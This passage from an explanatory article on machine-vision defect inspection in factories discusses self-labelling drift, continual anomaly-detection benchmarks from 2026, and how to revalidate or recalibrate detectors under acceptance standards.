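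Experts traced the sticks' problem to a damaged ink dispenser that smudged the print. For the bottles, the lighting had changed and a new defect had appeared, an open mark in the body. Filtering helped with the lighting, but Abbassi and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't train a classifier to recognise new types of defect. They also recommend alerting the maintenance team, which was the real solution for the ink dispenser.

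### How slow drift can make defects look normal

Self-labelling is most dangerous when a product deteriorates slowly. Suppose a new print has a darkness of 100, inspectors reject anything below 70, and the palest good print in the training set is at 80. The classifier confidently passes prints up to 5 units paler than the palest it has learned as good. The ink then fades by 3 units a month, and the factory retrains the classifier every month on its own verdicts.

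In the first month the palest prints are at 77, so the classifier passes them and is then trained on them as good examples. The same happens at 74 the next month, and then at 71. In the fourth month it passes prints at 68, which are defective. The confidence filter doesn't catch this drift because no single step exceeds 3 units. The second filter would also miss it if engineers refitted that filter each month to the latest images.

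Keeping that filter fixed to the original images limits how far the classifier can drift. If the filter rejected anything more than 8 units paler than 80, it would exclude the prints at 71 and stop the process in the third month. This works only if the tolerance is small enough, because a filter that allowed 15 units would let the defective prints through. Abbassi and colleagues report the effect of one update, so their results don't show what happens over many.

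The more reliable protection is a fixed set of parts that people have labelled, including some just on the wrong side of the limit. If every new version must reject a print at 69, the second update fails, because a classifier that has learned to accept prints at 74 also accepts one at 69. This failure shows up before the line has produced any defective prints.

People can also label a small selection of images instead of leaving all the labels to the model. Mascha tried this with weld images from a second camera whose lighting and angle differed from those in training. The system chose 500 images for people to label, and the network was retrained with them. Its accuracy, averaged over good and defective welds, rose from 79.6% to 92.6% when the system chose images with high distance scores, and to 89.6% when it chose at random.

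### Benchmarks for detectors that keep learning

Continual learning means updating a model on new data in stages, without access to all the old data. The main danger is forgetting, a loss of performance on earlier products or conditions. Two 2026 benchmarks measure forgetting in anomaly detectors.

Weatherly and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge*, simulated gradual drift on photographs of magnetic tiles. They changed the images in ten steps of increasing severity, with separate tests for colour, blur and geometry. Each detector received new good images at every step. They also used a more common test, in which the detector learns the 15 products in MVTec AD one after another. The table gives the average AUROC over all steps or products after the last update.

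| Detector | Products in sequence | Colour drift | Blur drift | Geometric drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNE | 50.0% | 52.0% | 55.5% | 48.0% |
| IUF | 50.8% | 52.1% | 51.6% | 52.5% |
| UCAD | 79.8% | 56.6% | 58.2% | 48.0% |
| PatchCore with replay | 92.5% | 83.6% | 83.2% | 50.9% |
| DINOSaur | 96.8% | 92.8% | 89.1% | 51.9% |

Ordinary PatchCore, when it could replay 100 stored images from earlier steps, did better on nearly every test than DNE, IUF and UCAD, which were designed for continual learning. This may be partly because earlier evaluations of DNE and IUF used artificial anomalies in training, whereas Weatherly and Lin allowed only good images.

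DINOSaur, their own method, leaves a pretrained network unchanged and stores a separate memory bank for each step or product. For a new image, it picks the bank whose training images are most similar overall, then compares each patch only with stored patches from nearby positions. DINOSaur also used a newer pretrained network than PatchCore in this test, so the comparison does not show how much of its lead comes from the memory design.

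Weatherly and Lin measure forgetting as a detector's best AUROC on an earlier step minus its final AUROC on that step. PatchCore lost 2.3 points on the sequence of products. On colour drift it gained 4.3 points, because later images helped with earlier conditions. DINOSaur lost nothing on either, since new banks don't alter old ones.

A factory needs more than a low forgetting score. With its threshold set from the good training images, DINOSaur caught 86% of defective tiles under colour drift and 68% under blur. If nobody checked the images in each new bank, it would also store slowly deteriorating parts as good, and it would keep accepting them because it never discards a bank.

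No detector handled geometric drift, in which the tiles were rotated by up to 20 degrees as well as shifted, scaled and sheared. Weatherly and Lin suggest that detectors would need features that stay stable under such changes. At a camera station, repairing the fixture would usually be easier than developing such a detector.

The benchmark also timed the detectors on small computers like those a factory might mount beside a camera. On an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, DINOSaur took 92 milliseconds per image, PatchCore 119 and UCAD 957. IUF did not fit in the Jetson's memory. On a Raspberry Pi 5, which has no suitable graphics processor, DINOSaur took 631 milliseconds. DINOSaur can learn a new product on the Jetson in under 30 seconds, so computing time is unlikely to delay an update.

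Marcjan, Wilk-Kołodziejczyk and Corizzo (2026), in *InCLAD*, tested nine detectors on products from five public collections, arranged in 17 sequences. They compared a plain version of each detector, which simply learns the next product, with a continual version that keeps either some old images or a separate memory for each product. On the sequences from single collections, the average AUROC was 58.8% for the plain versions and 73.7% for the continual ones. Learning later products reduced performance on earlier ones by an average of 8.8 points in the plain versions and 2.7 points in the continual ones.

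These averages include weak detectors. The three best continual detectors reached about 79% on a mixed sequence of 27 products. The order of the products also mattered, with an average of 76.4% when the easiest came first and 70.8% when the hardest came first.

InCLAD tests the arrival of new products, not gradual changes such as an ageing lamp. Many factories can handle new products more simply, because the production order already identifies the part under the camera. They can keep a separate frozen detector for each product and have the PLC select the right one, which avoids forgetting. Gradual drift within one product is harder to handle. Marcjan and colleagues warn that continual-learning systems can accumulate errors if nobody monitors the changes, and they recommend regular audits on recent production data.

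### Adapting a system without losing its acceptance

A detector that updates itself every night may suit new images better, but each new version is untested. The draft Annex 22 and the German machine vision standard are both written for a system that stays fixed, so a changed model needs a new assessment. Good performance on recent images does not replace that assessment. In the stick inspection, a model had to reach an F1 score of at least 90% on validation images before it was put on the line. The retrained model scored 88.0% and would have failed, yet Abbassi and colleagues advise deploying it because future sticks will probably resemble the recent ones. That advice may be sound, but anyone who follows it has to change the acceptance criterion openly instead of ignoring it.

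When repair is impossible or has to wait, a factory has three main options.

**Freezing the model and referring more parts** keeps the accepted version in place and has people judge the images it can't handle. In the lamp example, if the station referred parts above the single-image limit instead of rejecting them, 5% of good parts would go to an operator on day 29. That is 50 extra parts on a line that makes 1,000 a day, which is manageable while the factory waits for a new lamp but expensive if the change is permanent. This approach is safe only if the drift doesn't lower the scores of defective parts. If a haze hid scratches, for example, the scratched parts would not be referred.

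**Recalibrating only the threshold** is quick, and it works if the scores of good and defective parts shift by the same amount. Suppose defective parts score 20 on average, with a standard deviation of 3. At the original threshold of 16.2, the station misses about 10% of them. If the fading lamp adds 2 to all scores, raising the threshold to 18.2 restores both error rates. But if the dimmer light also hides the defects, so that defective parts still average 20, the new threshold misses about 27% of them. Recalibrating on good parts alone would not reveal the difference, because the false reject rate returns to 0.1% in both cases. The factory has to photograph its defective test parts again under the present light. A new threshold is also a change to the accepted system, even though the network is the same.

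**Retraining in tested releases** is the only one of the three options that can teach the model a new defect or surface. Engineers collect and label images, train a new version, freeze it and test it before it replaces the old one. Releases can be months apart, so the factory still needs referral or closer human inspection in the meantime.

The amount of retesting can depend on what has changed. Posset says the Roche factory repeats the comparison with human inspectors on particles only after a change at the particle-detection stations. By the same reasoning, replacing a lamp with an identical one might need only the routine test parts and a check of the score chart, while a retrained network needs the full acceptance test because retraining can change its result for any part.

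A new release should also be compared with the old one on the same parts. If each misses three of 300 defective parts, their miss rates are equal, but they may have missed different parts. If the new release misses three cracks that the old one caught, that would be a reason to withhold it, even if its total number of misses meets the target.
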